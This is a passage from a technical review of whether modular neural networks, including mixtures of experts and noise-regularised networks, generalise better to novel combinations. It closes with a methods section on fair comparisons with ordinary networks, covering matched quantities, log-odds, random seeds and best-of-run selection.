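The choice of test can also favour the modular network. A mask with a penalty on size will easily find a compact circuit in a weight-sparse network. The same mask could miss reuse in an ordinary network, which might reuse a pattern of activity spread across thousands of units, as in the networks that Saha and colleagues studied. Activation patching can copy a whole pattern at once, so it is less likely to miss this kind of reuse.

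## What happens when modular networks meet new combinations

A researcher can measure the effect of modularity directly by training a modular network and an ordinary one on the same examples, then testing both on combinations that neither has seen. Researchers have mostly done this with small networks and artificial tasks. Some of the modular networks generalised far better than ordinary ones, but the advantage depended on where the boundaries between modules lay, and training rarely put those boundaries in the right place without help.

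### Two separate channels

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, used a task where the right boundary is obvious. The network receives two numbers and has to output the height of a bell-shaped hill at that point:

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²)).

The hill has a height of 1 where x₁ and x₂ are both zero and slopes down equally in every direction. Training used only points where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and the test used points where they have opposite signs. The test therefore used new pairs of familiar x₁ and x₂ values.

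This function is a sum of two one-variable functions, with a third function applied to the result:

f(x₁, x₂) = χ(ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)), where ψ₁(x) = ψ₂(x) = x² and χ(s) = e^(−2s).

Qian and colleagues compared three networks. The modular one processes each number in its own channel and then combines the results. The second is fully connected, with the same number of units and layers but no separate channels. The third is like the modular one, except that its first layer mixes the two numbers. The modular network's loss was nearly the same on the unfamiliar quadrants as on the familiar ones. The other two networks had a large gap between the two losses.

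The test point (0.5, −0.5) shows why the channels help. The first channel has learned from training points such as (0.5, 0.5) that 0.5 contributes 0.25, and the second has learned from points such as (−0.5, −0.5) that −0.5 also contributes 0.25. The later layers have often received a total of 0.5 in training, for which the right answer is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Only the pairing is new, so each part of the network handles values it has already seen. Qian and colleagues plotted the output of each channel and found a quadratic curve, as this explanation predicts.

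A fully connected network could compute the hill in the same way, but the training data do little to favor that solution, because any surface that matches the hill in the two training quadrants has zero training loss, whatever its shape in the other two. The fully connected network also received x₁ and x₂ as separate inputs, so its failure did not come from difficulty separating them.

The result was similar when the researchers replaced the hill with randomly chosen wave functions and withheld random patches of the input space. The ordinary networks did about as well as the modular one on the familiar patches but much worse on the withheld ones. Testing only on familiar inputs would have missed nearly all of the benefit of modularity.

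However, the modular network did not always find the right function. In about two or three of 20 runs, it learned a different one that fits the training data equally well. A simple example is a network in which each channel returns x² for positive numbers and −x² for negative ones, and the later layers ignore the sign of the total:

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2|ψ(x₁) + ψ(x₂)|).

When both numbers have the same sign, this gives exactly the right height. At (0.5, −0.5), the two contributions cancel and the network outputs 1 instead of 0.37. The training set allows this mistake because its two numbers always have the same sign, just as color and shape always vary together in a training set of only red cubes and blue balls. Good boundaries reduced the number of functions the network could learn but still left more than one.

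Qian and colleagues also varied how much of the input space the training data covered. They discarded the five best and five worst of the 20 runs at each setting, so their averages describe typical runs and exclude occasional failures. The modular network learned the whole hill once the training data covered two of the four quadrants. The other networks improved gradually and came close only when the data covered almost all of the space. The benefit of modularity was large with partial coverage but nearly disappeared with full coverage.

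The modules also had to be deep enough to compute their functions. In a related task with four numbers and four functions, one-layer modules left some of the computation to the shared layers that followed. Most two-layer modules computed their whole function, even when the shared part of the network was deeper.

### Noise that sorts connections into modules

Qian and colleagues drew the module boundaries by hand for the hill task, but in separate experiments they tried to make training find them. They used a fully connected network with four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 units, and four outputs. Each output depends on just one input, through its own random function. Ordinary training solves this task by mixing the inputs in the early layers and separating them later, so no modules form.

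The researchers then added random noise to the activity of every unit during training. For a unit with activity *h*, the noise variance was proportional to |*h*|^α. With α = 0, all units had equally strong noise, and the network stayed mixed. With α = 1 or α = 2, more active units had stronger noise, and the connections separated into four groups, one for each input.

The noise in a unit reaches the next layer through the unit's outgoing weights. On average it adds a squared error of

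σ² Σ *w*² |*h*|^α,

where σ sets the overall strength of the noise and the sum covers every outgoing weight *w* of every unit. Training with noise therefore resembles training with this sum as a penalty.

A small example shows how the penalty can separate two signals. Suppose two units have to pass on two numbers, and only one of the numbers is nonzero at a time. In a separate arrangement, each unit carries one number and its outgoing weight is 1. In a mixed arrangement, one unit carries (x₁ + x₂)/√2, the other carries (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and the next layer recovers both numbers using weights of size 1/√2. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the sum Σ *w*² |*h*|^α is:

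| Type of noise | Separate units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every unit (α = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Variance grows with activity (α = 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Variance grows with squared activity (α = 2) | 1 | 1 |

Noise of equal strength in every unit does not favour keeping the numbers apart. With α = 1, spreading one number over two units increases the error. With α = 2, both arrangements give the same error, and Qian and colleagues found that a purely linear network stayed mixed under this kind of noise. Nonlinear units favoured separation, though the researchers could analyse that case only approximately. The effect was weaker for units whose output levels off at high input.

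Qian and colleagues then removed the noise and used the sum as a penalty in the training loss. This again produced four groups, but the usual penalty on squared weights did not. In a small linear network, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights led to few connections but no modules. This matters for weight-sparse training because removing connections doesn't by itself sort the remaining ones into groups.

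Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, did produce modules. It adds noise whose variance grows with the square of a unit's activity. An ordinary comparison network trained with dropout may therefore already be under some pressure to become modular.

The penalty could also adapt the boundaries to the task. In one version, the researchers blended two of the four inputs before applying the functions. The network's first layer then had three groups, with both blended inputs in one group, and the later layers had four. When the blending came after the functions, the network kept all four streams apart until the last layer. Building in four separate channels from the start would have prevented the early blending that the first version requires.

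In small networks, stronger noise led to clearer modules but also a higher test loss, even though the researchers switched off the noise for the test. They chose σ = 0.1 as a reasonable compromise. The test used familiar kinds of input, so the higher loss is the sort of drawback of modularity that researchers usually report.

The more serious limitation is the amount of data. To learn that an output ignores a particular input, a network has to compare training examples that lie close together. If the task has *D* inputs, each with a range of length *L*, and examples need to be within a distance Δ of each other, the required number of examples is roughly

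N ≈ β*D*(*L*/Δ)^*D*,

where β allows for imprecise estimates. With *L*/Δ = 5, a task with four inputs has 625 small regions to fill, and a task with eight has 390,625. Qian and colleagues varied *D* and found that the number of examples the network needed before modules appeared did grow exponentially. A learner that already knew the boundaries could treat the task as *D* separate one-input problems and would need no more examples than for one of them.

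This makes the penalty least useful when many regions are unfamiliar, which is when modularity would help most. Training data spread evenly over the input space and dense enough to reveal the boundaries will leave few such regions. Qian and colleagues also did not test whether networks that became modular through noise or the penalty could handle withheld regions; the network that succeeded on the hill was modular by design.

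### Modules that start in the wrong place

A network can have an architecture that suits the task and still fail to learn the right division of labour. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, tested this on functions of the form

y(**x**) = (1/√*k*) Σ *g*ᵢ(**u**ᵢ · **x**).

Here **x** is a list of *m* numbers and each *g*ᵢ is a combination of sine waves. Each part of the task depends on the input only through one direction, **u**ᵢ. For example, if **u**ᵢ gives equal weight to the first two numbers and ignores the rest, *g*ᵢ depends only on the sum of those two numbers. In the matching modular network, each module uses the input only along one adjustable direction, and the network adds the modules' outputs.

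In theory, this should be a large advantage. Boopathy and colleagues modelled networks as linear functions of their weights, a common simplification that makes the mathematics tractable. In their model, the number of training examples an ordinary network needs grows exponentially with *m*. For a modular network whose modules each take only a few dimensions as input, the number doesn't depend on *m*.

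The researchers trained networks of nine different sizes on tasks with up to nine dimensions and measured how many examples each needed to reach a fixed test error. When the modules started with random directions, the modular networks needed more examples than the ordinary ones. The modular architecture could represent the solution, but it was hard to find with standard training.

Boopathy and colleagues therefore looked for good directions before the main training began. Viewed along the right direction, examples that are close together tend to have similar outputs, so a module can fit them with small weights. Along a wrong direction, neighbouring examples may have very different outputs, and fitting them takes large weights. The method adjusts the directions to minimise

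Σ ‖θᵢ‖² = **y**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**y**,

where θᵢ are the weights that module *i* would need, **y** is the list of correct outputs, and **K** records how similar each pair of examples looks along the current directions. The main training then adjusts the directions and the rest of the network together.

With this starting point, the modular network needed fewer examples than either the ordinary network or the modular one with random directions. It did nearly as well as a network that received the true directions. Freezing the directions after the initial search made the results significantly worse, so the search seems to find a good starting point rather than the final directions. Contrary to the theory, the amount of data required still grew with the number of dimensions, which Boopathy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks.

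They also tried a version in which each part of the task depends on the distance between **x** and a fixed point. They built the distance calculation into the modular network, which makes the task easier for it.

| Network | Test loss (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.30 (0.22) |
| Modular, random start | 0.56 (0.14) |
| Modular, aligned start | 0.39 (0.10) |

On this task, the modular network beat the ordinary one even with a random start. The two modular networks differed by only about one standard error, which is little evidence that alignment helped.

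The training and test inputs in both tasks come from the same source, so the results concern how much data a network needs rather than how it handles novel combinations. They still show that modular architecture alone can be a disadvantage, and that the cause can be poor training rather than a limit on what the network can represent. This fits the mathematical analysis by Jarvis and colleagues, in which modular networks needed exactly the right boundary to generalise fully.

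### Six photographs at once

Boopathy and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the network has to name the class of each of six small photographs, such as cat, airplane or ship. The photographs are joined into one long list of numbers. In one version, the test uses only combinations of classes that did not appear in training.

| Network | Standard test, % correct | Withheld combinations, % correct | Difference |
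|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.92 | 42.56 | 0.36 |
| Modular, random start | 45.66 | 45.26 | 0.40 |
| Modular, aligned start | 50.49 | 49.90 | 0.59 |

The aligned modular network was 7.3 points more accurate than the ordinary one on withheld combinations, with standard errors of at most 0.15 points. Boopathy and colleagues present this as evidence that their method generalises to new combinations, but the modular network was also 7.6 points more accurate on the standard test. It was better at recognising photographs in general, and each of the three networks had nearly the same accuracy on both tests.

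The standard test also contains some new combinations, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. There are a million possible sequences of six classes and a million training inputs, so by chance about 37% of the sequences in the standard test would be missing from the training set. Each gap would still be below one percentage point after correcting for this.

This task probably requires too little combining to reveal a difference. The right name for the third photograph doesn't depend on the other five, so a network only has to ignore them. In the hill task, by contrast, the answer depends on both numbers together.

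The modular network's design explains much of its lead. After their first layer, all of its modules use the same weights, so a module that learns about cats from the first photograph can also recognise them in the sixth. The ordinary network has to learn about cats separately in each position. The designers built in the kind of reuse that ordinary networks failed to learn in Csordás and colleagues' double-addition experiment.

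The two networks also differ in size. The modular one has 32 modules, each with a first layer as large as the ordinary network's. The comparison therefore combines the effects of separation, weight sharing and additional parameters.

Comparing the two modular networks is more informative because they differ only in their starting weights. Alignment raised accuracy on withheld combinations by 4.6 points. Before any training on the task, an aligned module responded to only one photograph. A module with random starting weights came to respond mostly to one photograph during training, but less cleanly. The advantage of alignment disappeared when the researchers added strong noise to the training photographs, although both modular networks still outperformed the ordinary one at most noise levels.

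### Specialisation with few rules and many

Mixtures of experts have no fixed boundaries in their input, so good specialisation depends on the router, or gate. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained about 20,000 small networks to find out how well gates learn to specialise the experts and how much that specialisation matters.

In their simplest task, the network receives two numbers and a label that identifies a rule. Each rule is a different weighted sum of the numbers, such as 2x₁ − x₂. The researchers varied the number of rules from 2 to 32 and gave each modular network as many modules as there were rules. They compared four designs:

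- an ordinary network that receives the numbers and the label;
- a modular network whose gate also sees both;
- a modular network whose gate sees only the label;
- a modular network with a fixed gate that sends each rule to its own module.

The fixed gate gave the best results in most comparisons. Its advantage was substantial with many rules but small with few, where an ordinary network often did as well or better. With only two rules, an ordinary network can presumably learn both without much interference.

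Modular networks with learned gates usually beat ordinary ones too, though often only by a little. Their modules did not specialise well. In one network, a module was never active and another handled two rules, a problem known as collapse. Collapse worsened as the number of rules grew, which is when good specialisation would have been most valuable. Giving the gate only the label, which was exactly the information it needed, helped slightly but did not solve the problem.

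Mittal and colleagues also tested the networks outside the training distribution, using larger numbers and, for two of the three architectures, sequences of a different length. Perfect specialisation helped there as well. Mittal and colleagues did not withhold any pairing of familiar parts. They also generated new data for every training step, so their results can't show whether specialisation matters more when data are scarce, as the hill task suggests it should.

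A fixed gate requires a researcher to know which rule applies to each example. This is easy with artificial data and usually impossible with ordinary text, where nobody has a complete list of the rules. Mittal and colleagues conclude that modular networks need something more than a gate and standard training, for example a penalty that spreads work across modules. An even spread prevents collapse, but it doesn't ensure that the modules match the rules. For example, four modules could each handle a quarter of every rule, which would divide the work evenly without any module specialising.

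### Ordinary networks with more varied data

Ordinary networks can also learn to handle new combinations, but their success depends heavily on how varied their training data is. Uselis and colleagues studied this with a grid like the one for red balls and blue cubes. Each of two concepts, such as colour and shape, has *n* values, and each value appears in *k* combinations during training. With *k* = 2, the network trains on 8 of 16 combinations when *n* is 4, but only 20 of 100 when *n* is 10.

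Uselis and colleagues found that adding more values and more combinations improved generalisation, even though the larger grid leaves more combinations for the test. Memorising each pairing is less useful to a network that sees ten colours in different pairings.

As variety increased, the internal representations passed through three stages. With little variety, the networks relied on features that happened to correlate with the right answer in training. With moderate variety, they learned features that distinguished the concepts but did not simply add together. They reached the additive colour-plus-shape form only with high variety.

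The networks were mostly ResNet-50, a standard design for images, and replacing it with a transformer did not improve generalisation. Uselis and colleagues deliberately made the conditions favourable by saving several versions of each network during training and choosing the one with the highest test accuracy. The results therefore show what ordinary networks can achieve in good conditions, and a developer who couldn't look at the test data might do worse. Large pretrained vision models did better than chance on similar tests but were far from perfect.

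In these experiments, which included no modular networks, ordinary networks improved as the training data included more combinations. Qian and colleagues found the same when they varied the coverage of the hill. Separate channels and varied data seem partly interchangeable, because each rules out solutions that treat a combination as a single unit. A modular network might therefore have a clear advantage on one training set and none on another that covers more combinations.

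Real data may often have poor coverage. Uselis and colleagues counted pairs of nouns and adjectives in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and found that most possible pairs never appeared. Plausible phrases such as "melted apple" were rare or absent. Collecting more data of the same kind might add few new pairs, so modularity could still help.

### How many experts to use at once

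The evidence closest to large language models comes from mixtures of experts. Zhao and colleagues tested these on new combinations, but they varied how many experts were active rather than how modular the network was. The researchers who built the weight-sparse, clustered and gradient-routed language models did not report how those models handle new combinations.

The researchers first trained transformers on SRAVEN, the grid puzzles with hidden rules, and tested them on the withheld combinations of rules. They gave each layer eight experts and varied how many the router could use for each token.

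A single expert gave the lowest accuracy at every level of difficulty. Two experts, a common choice in practice, did about as well as larger numbers on easy puzzles but worse on harder ones. Once a puzzle had four or more rules, accuracy was highest when the number of active experts roughly matched the number of rules, and the differences between settings grew. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each expert specialises in particular rules, and that a puzzle with five rules therefore needs about five experts.

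That is possible, but harder puzzles may simply need more computation, and activating more experts increases the computation for each token. Accuracy on familiar combinations of rules showed a similar pattern, so the benefit does not seem to be specific to new ones. Zhao and colleagues compared mixtures only with each other. Comparing them with an ordinary transformer that used the same amount of computation per token would have helped distinguish the two explanations, as would checking which experts handled which rules.

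Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They write the total error, up to constant factors, as

E(*k*) = *N*²/*k* + √((*Nkd*/*m*) log(*T*/*k*)),

where *k* is the number of active experts, *T* the total number of experts, *N* the number of skills, *m* the number of training examples and *d* the complexity of the router. The first term falls as more experts share the work of covering all pairs of skills. The second represents the difficulty of learning which experts to choose. They conclude that the best *k* lies somewhere between very few experts and all of them, and that it increases with the difficulty of the task.

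The formula doesn't support this conclusion. If every expert is active, *k* equals *T* and the logarithm is zero, so the second term disappears. The first term is also smallest in that case, so by this formula, using every expert is always best.

A theorem earlier in the same work contains a slightly different expression, with log *T* in place of log(*T*/*k*). Putting this into the formula and ignoring the smaller terms gives a best value of

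*k* ∝ *N*(*m*/(*d* log *T*))^(1/3),

which does grow in proportion to the number of skills, as long as it stays below *T*. But *N* is the number of skills in the whole task, and the theory assumes that each input combines exactly two of them. In the SRAVEN experiment, the whole task always had eight rules, and the researchers varied how many appeared in one puzzle. Even the corrected formula therefore doesn't explain the experimental result.

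Zhao and colleagues' second experiment used Skill-Mix, where a model writes a short text that shows several named skills. They changed the number of active experts in two finished language models without any further training. One was Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer and normally uses two. The standard errors imply only five test items in each condition, so the scores convert to the following numbers of items, out of five, on which Mixtral earned full marks:

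| Active experts | One skill | Two skills | Three skills | Four skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (normal) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 or 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6, 7 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues take the last column as evidence that combining four skills requires four or five experts. But the difference is one success in five compared with none, which could easily be luck. Mixtral's results with three and eight experts are also identical on every measure at every difficulty, which is very unlikely to happen by chance and may be a copying error.

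The zero for three skills at the normal setting is also misleading. A text gets full marks only if it also stays on topic, makes sense and keeps within a length limit. On a separate measure, Mixtral showed all three skills on every item, so it combined the skills successfully and lost marks for one of the other requirements.

The other model, DBRX, has 16 experts per layer and normally uses four. It showed a weak trend in the same direction as the SRAVEN results. When the task required four skills, DBRX earned credit for 40% of them on average with its usual four experts, 65% with seven and 70% with 14, but only 25% with all 16. Each figure again comes from about five items.

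Both models were also trained with a fixed number of active experts, so testing them with any other number departs from their training conditions. This mismatch is a more likely cause of Mixtral's near-total failure on single skills with three experts than the task needing exactly two. Nakamura and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate model for each setting. They found that more active experts helped in mathematics, which agrees with the SRAVEN results, but this advantage could likewise come from the additional computation.

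## How to compare a modular and an ordinary network fairly

A modular network and an ordinary one usually differ in more than modularity. Boopathy and colleagues' modular photograph classifier had more parameters than the ordinary one, and Zhao and colleagues increased the computation per token whenever they activated more experts. No two networks can be equal in every respect, so a researcher has to choose which quantities to match. That choice affects what the result means and can change which network performs better.

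### What to match

| Matched on | What the comparison can show | What usually still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on familiar text | Whether equally good predictors generalise differently | Size, computation or length of training |
| Nonzero parameters | Whether the same number of connections does more when they form modules | Computation; freedom to choose where the connections go |
| Training compute | What a developer gives up to get modularity | Loss; often the amount of data |
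| Training data | What each network learns from the same examples | Loss; often computation |

If a modular network predicts familiar text slightly worse than an ordinary one, matching them on loss requires weakening the ordinary network, either by making it smaller or by using a version saved earlier in training. Gao and colleagues matched networks on loss when they compared circuit sizes. Neither network then has an advantage on familiar text, so any difference on novel combinations probably reflects how they generalise. Both ways of weakening the network are worth trying, because Liu and colleagues found that larger models can do better on other tasks than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

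Matching networks on nonzero parameters does not match them on capacity, because the positions of the connections also store information in a weight-sparse network but not in an ordinary network that uses all its weights. Gao and colleagues note that the number of bits needed to record those positions grows roughly as *L*₀ log *N*, where *L*₀ is the number of nonzero weights and *N* the total number. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, each position takes about 11 bits, in addition to the weight's value.

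Comparing the networks at equal compute shows how much performance a developer would give up by choosing the modular one. Weight-sparse models need so much computation that an ordinary network with the same compute budget could be far larger and would probably score higher on almost any test. That would be a good reason not to build a product this way, but only weak evidence about whether modular circuits combine concepts badly, because much of the extra computation comes from how chips multiply matrices.

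Mixtures of experts show how much the result of a comparison can depend on what is held equal. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) compares them with ordinary transformers of the same total size and finds that the mixtures do as well on tasks that depend on memory but worse on reasoning. But a mixture uses only some of its parameters for each token, so at equal total size it also does less computation.

Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, compared mixtures and ordinary networks with the same total parameters and training compute. With about 2 billion parameters, the best mixture predicted held-out text better than the ordinary network, but it had trained on 4.6 times as much text. To match the data too, they trained mixtures on the ordinary network's smaller dataset several times over. In models with 7 billion parameters,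 this worsened prediction only slightly, and the mixture still beat the ordinary network. But it scored 24.6% on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions on which guessing would give 25%, while a mixture trained on fresh text scored 32.9%. After fine-tuning, the mixtures trained on repeated text did best, so the result depends on whether the models are tested before or after fine-tuning.

The size of the budget also affects which network does better. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), mixtures with 20 million active parameters did worse than ordinary networks after training on 400 million tokens, but better after 2 billion.

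A practical solution is to train ordinary networks of different sizes for different lengths of time. The researcher can then compare the modular network with the ordinary network that has the same loss, the one that used the same compute, and the one trained on the same data, and report all three results.

### The extra cost on novel combinations

A modular network may do worse on novel combinations simply because it does worse on everything. To separate the two, a researcher can subtract the ordinary network's generalisation gap from the modular network's:

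extra cost = (*F*_mod − *N*_mod) − (*F*_ord − *N*_ord),

where *F* is accuracy on familiar combinations and *N* is accuracy on novel ones. The numbers below are invented.

| | Familiar, % | Novel, % | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99 | 80 | 19 |
| Modular network | 97 | 60 | 37 |
| Cost of modularity, points | 2 | 20 | 18 |

The modular network is 2 points worse than the ordinary one on familiar combinations and 20 points worse on novel ones, so its disadvantage grows by 18 points. A report that covered only familiar combinations would show just the 2-point disadvantage. If the disadvantage were smaller on novel combinations than on familiar ones, modularity would have narrowed the gap between familiar and novel performance.

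A network can have a small gap between its accuracy on familiar and novel combinations because it does poorly on both. If the modular network had scored 50% on familiar combinations and 45% on novel ones, its gap would be 14 points smaller than the ordinary network's, even though it would be less accurate on both kinds of combination. Researchers should therefore report all four accuracies alongside the difference between the gaps.

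### Why 18 points might mean nothing

Percentage points can also mislead when one of the scores is close to 100%. The drop from 99% to 97% looks small, but it triples the number of errors. Accuracy can't rise above 100%, so differences in ability near the top produce only small differences in score. This ceiling effect makes the modular network's drop in accuracy on familiar combinations look small and its extra drop on new combinations look large.

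One remedy is to convert each accuracy *p* to log-odds:

logit(*p*) = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ).

An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 99% becomes 4.60. The invented example then looks quite different.

| | Familiar, log-odds | Novel, log-odds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 4.60 | 1.39 | 3.21 |
| Modular network | 3.48 | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Cost of modularity | 1.12 | 0.98 | −0.14 |

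Measured in odds, the extra loss on novel combinations disappears. The odds of a right answer fell from 99:1 to about 32:1 on familiar combinations, and from 4:1 to 1.5:1 on novel ones. Modularity divided the odds by about three in both cases, as one might expect from a general loss of ability.

Research on image classifiers gives some support for using log-odds. When researchers plot many classifiers' accuracy on a shifted test set against their accuracy on the original one, the points lie close to a straight line. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that for two shifts, a line explains 98% of the variation when accuracy is expressed in percentages and almost all of it when accuracy is expressed in log-odds. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) finds that log-odds fit slightly better than a similar scale based on the normal distribution.

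These were new photographs of familiar kinds of object, so novel combinations may not follow the same line. A researcher can check this by plotting the family of ordinary networks. The line through them gives the novel accuracy to expect from an ordinary network with any given familiar accuracy:

logit(expected *N*) = *w* · logit(*F*) + *b*,

where *w* and *b* come from the fit. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) describes the standard measure, effective robustness, as the amount by which a model's actual accuracy exceeds this expectation. If ordinary networks with 97% on familiar combinations typically get 75% on novel ones, the modular network in the example is 15 points short, and modularity has probably damaged its ability to combine concepts. If they typically get 60%, it is no worse at this than any other network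 of its general ability.

The fit fails if every ordinary network scores nearly 100% on familiar combinations, as often happens on COGS. In that case, loss on the familiar examples can still distinguish the networks. Log-odds are also imprecise when accuracy is near 100%. With 1,000 test questions, 99% accuracy means 10 errors, and the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.32, more than twice the size of the −0.14 extra cost in the example.

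### A model design from research on depth

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem with depth in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*. They asked whether transformers with more layers are better at novel combinations. But adding layers adds parameters, and deeper networks also tend to have lower perplexity, so either difference could explain an improvement.

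They dealt with size first. Each time they added layers, they narrowed the feed-forward part of every layer (the part that processes each token separately) until the total number of parameters was the same again. For their medium-sized networks, which had 134 million parameters, the settings follow

width = 36,864 / (number of layers) − 1,024.

A 12-layer network therefore has a width of 2,048, and a 32-layer network has a width of 128. Petty and colleagues built similar families with 41 million and 374 million parameters. They pretrained every network on about 131 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on four tasks that test new combinations. The table gives the medium-sized networks' results on two of the tasks, COGS and turning active English sentences into passive ones.

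| Layers | Perplexity | COGS, novel sentences, % | Active to passive, novel sentences, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 22.3 | 65.5 | 29.9 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 71.1 | 59.3 |
| 6 | 18.7 | 74.3 | 49.4 |
| 12 | 18.1 | 73.0 | 87.1 |
| 32 | 19.2 | 75.7 | 94.8 |

Both perplexity and accuracy improved sharply with the first few added layers, so lower perplexity could still have caused the better generalisation. To correct for this, Petty and colleagues took a shallow network's final perplexity as a reference and fine-tuned each deeper network from the point in its training where it had reached the same perplexity. On COGS, deeper networks still generalised better, up to about six layers. At that point in training, the deeper networks had seen less text than the shallow one, so additional data can't explain their better generalisation.

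The last correction was for performance on the fine-tuning task itself. Deeper networks also had lower loss on familiar COGS sentences, so Petty and colleagues compared the networks at the points in fine-tuning when each network's loss on those sentences was 0.0002. The deeper networks again did better on novel sentences.

In another comparison from their full results, a network with 374 million parameters and 2 layers had the same perplexity, 18.6, as one with 134 million parameters and 26 layers. The smaller, deeper network scored 75.4% on COGS and the larger one 66.2%. A researcher who matched networks on perplexity alone could therefore find a 9-point difference that came from their shape. If a modular method changes the number of layers, the ordinary network should be given the same number.

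The study has weaknesses that a modular version should avoid. Both corrections used one run per condition, so small differences between neighbouring depths mean little. Each new layer also added its own attention mechanism, so total attention increased with depth while feed-forward processing decreased. Even with parameters matched, training time rose roughly in proportion to depth, because the layers run in sequence.

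The average also hid a difference that other work on COGS has found. Depth helped with familiar words in new positions, but even the largest deep networks consistently failed on new sentence structures. A comparison of modular and ordinary networks should therefore calculate the extra cost separately for each kind of novelty.

### Ruling out other explanations

Petty and colleagues tested seven to ten depths in each family, and a modular method should be tested over a similar range of strengths. For the clusterability method of Golechha and colleagues, for example, this means training networks with several values of λ, starting from zero. A steady fall in performance on new combinations as λ increases is more convincing evidence that modularity hurts than a drop at a single setting. Results from a single setting can mislead. Li and colleagues varied the share of parameters active for each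 token from 8.7% to 58%, and their 2-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models beat the ordinary network with the same compute only between about 15% and 48%.

Each setting also needs many runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer.

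On familiar kinds of sentence, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. If we compared only one modular network with one ordinary network on a test like this, the result would depend largely on chance.

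A standard formula gives the number of runs each method needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ points:

*n* ≈ 2 (2.8 *s* / δ)²,

where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. With *s* = 17, detecting a difference of 18 points takes about 14 runs per method, and detecting 5 points takes about 180. On COGS, where Kim and Linzen found standard deviations of 6 to 8 points, 5 points would take about 30. Even these figures assume that results cluster around an average. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment with 5,000 recurrent networks in which most failed to combine lookup tables but a few did it well. In such cases the share of runs that succeed is more informative than the mean.

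Some of the variation between runs comes from having too few test questions, so adding questions can be a better use of compute than adding runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this variation from real differences between the trained networks by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, which an unlimited test set would have reduced to an estimated 0.21. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation came from real differences between runs. Test questions are easy to add when a program generates the benchmark, which leaves more compute for additional runs.

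Both networks should also get the same amount of tuning. Nakamura and colleagues found that changing the learning rate or the starting weights could make memorisation and reasoning diverge in much the same way as changing the number of experts. A researcher could therefore mistake the effect of a poorly chosen learning rate for an effect of modularity.

A fair comparison also depends on how many attempts each network gets. Lu and Liu gave their ordinary training runs the same seed and data order as the runs with a teacher, which removed two sources of accidental difference. But they tried six settings for each teacher and reported the best one for each measure. Their findings held when they used a single setting for all measures, but in general it is risky to report only the best result. The best of six runs that differ only by chance will score, on average, about 1.3 standard deviations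 above the mean, which is about 9 points on COGS if the standard deviation is 7. A researcher who tried six modular networks, picked the one with the best test score and compared it with one ordinary network could therefore report a 9-point benefit that doesn't exist.

To test whether modularity itself has an effect, the researcher also needs a network that is equally constrained but not modular. For clusterability, the same penalty could apply to an equal number of randomly chosen connections instead of those that cross a boundary. For EMO, each document could get a random pool of experts of the usual size. If these networks do as badly on novel combinations as the modular ones, the cause is probably the smaller number of usable connections or the narrower choice of experts. If only the modular networks do worse, the grouping is a more likely cause.

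The last comparison tests modules that fit the task against modules that don't. For the red ball, one network would have a part for colour and a part for shape, while another would have parts of the same sizes divided by object. An artificial task makes this possible because the researcher knows its structure. If the colour-and-shape network generalises better than an ordinary one and the object network generalises worse, the effect of modularity on generalisation depends on where training puts the boundaries. This comparison would also help explain an average effect near zero, since the effects of good and bad boundaries could cancel out.

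The test must exclude new combinations that are equivalent to familiar ones. Measuring reuse inside the networks can show whether a gain came from shared parts.

### What each outcome would mean

The table below compares a modular network with an ordinary one trained on the same data. "Same" means the experiment had enough runs to rule out a difference large enough to matter, which is a stronger claim than finding no significant difference. Each conclusion applies only to the kinds of combination tested.

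| Perplexity of the modular network | Accuracy on novel combinations | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Better | Modularity improved generalisation, and perplexity hid the gain. If the equally constrained network improved as much, the constraint deserves the credit. |
| Same | Same | Modularity had no important cost or benefit on this test. |
| Same | Worse | Modularity had a cost that perplexity hid. Mismatched modules are one possible cause. |
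| Worse | Better | Modularity made prediction worse but generalisation better. Which matters more depends on the use. |
| Worse | Same | The cost is limited to prediction. Modularity may even help generalisation, if an ordinary network with equally poor perplexity does worse on novel combinations. |
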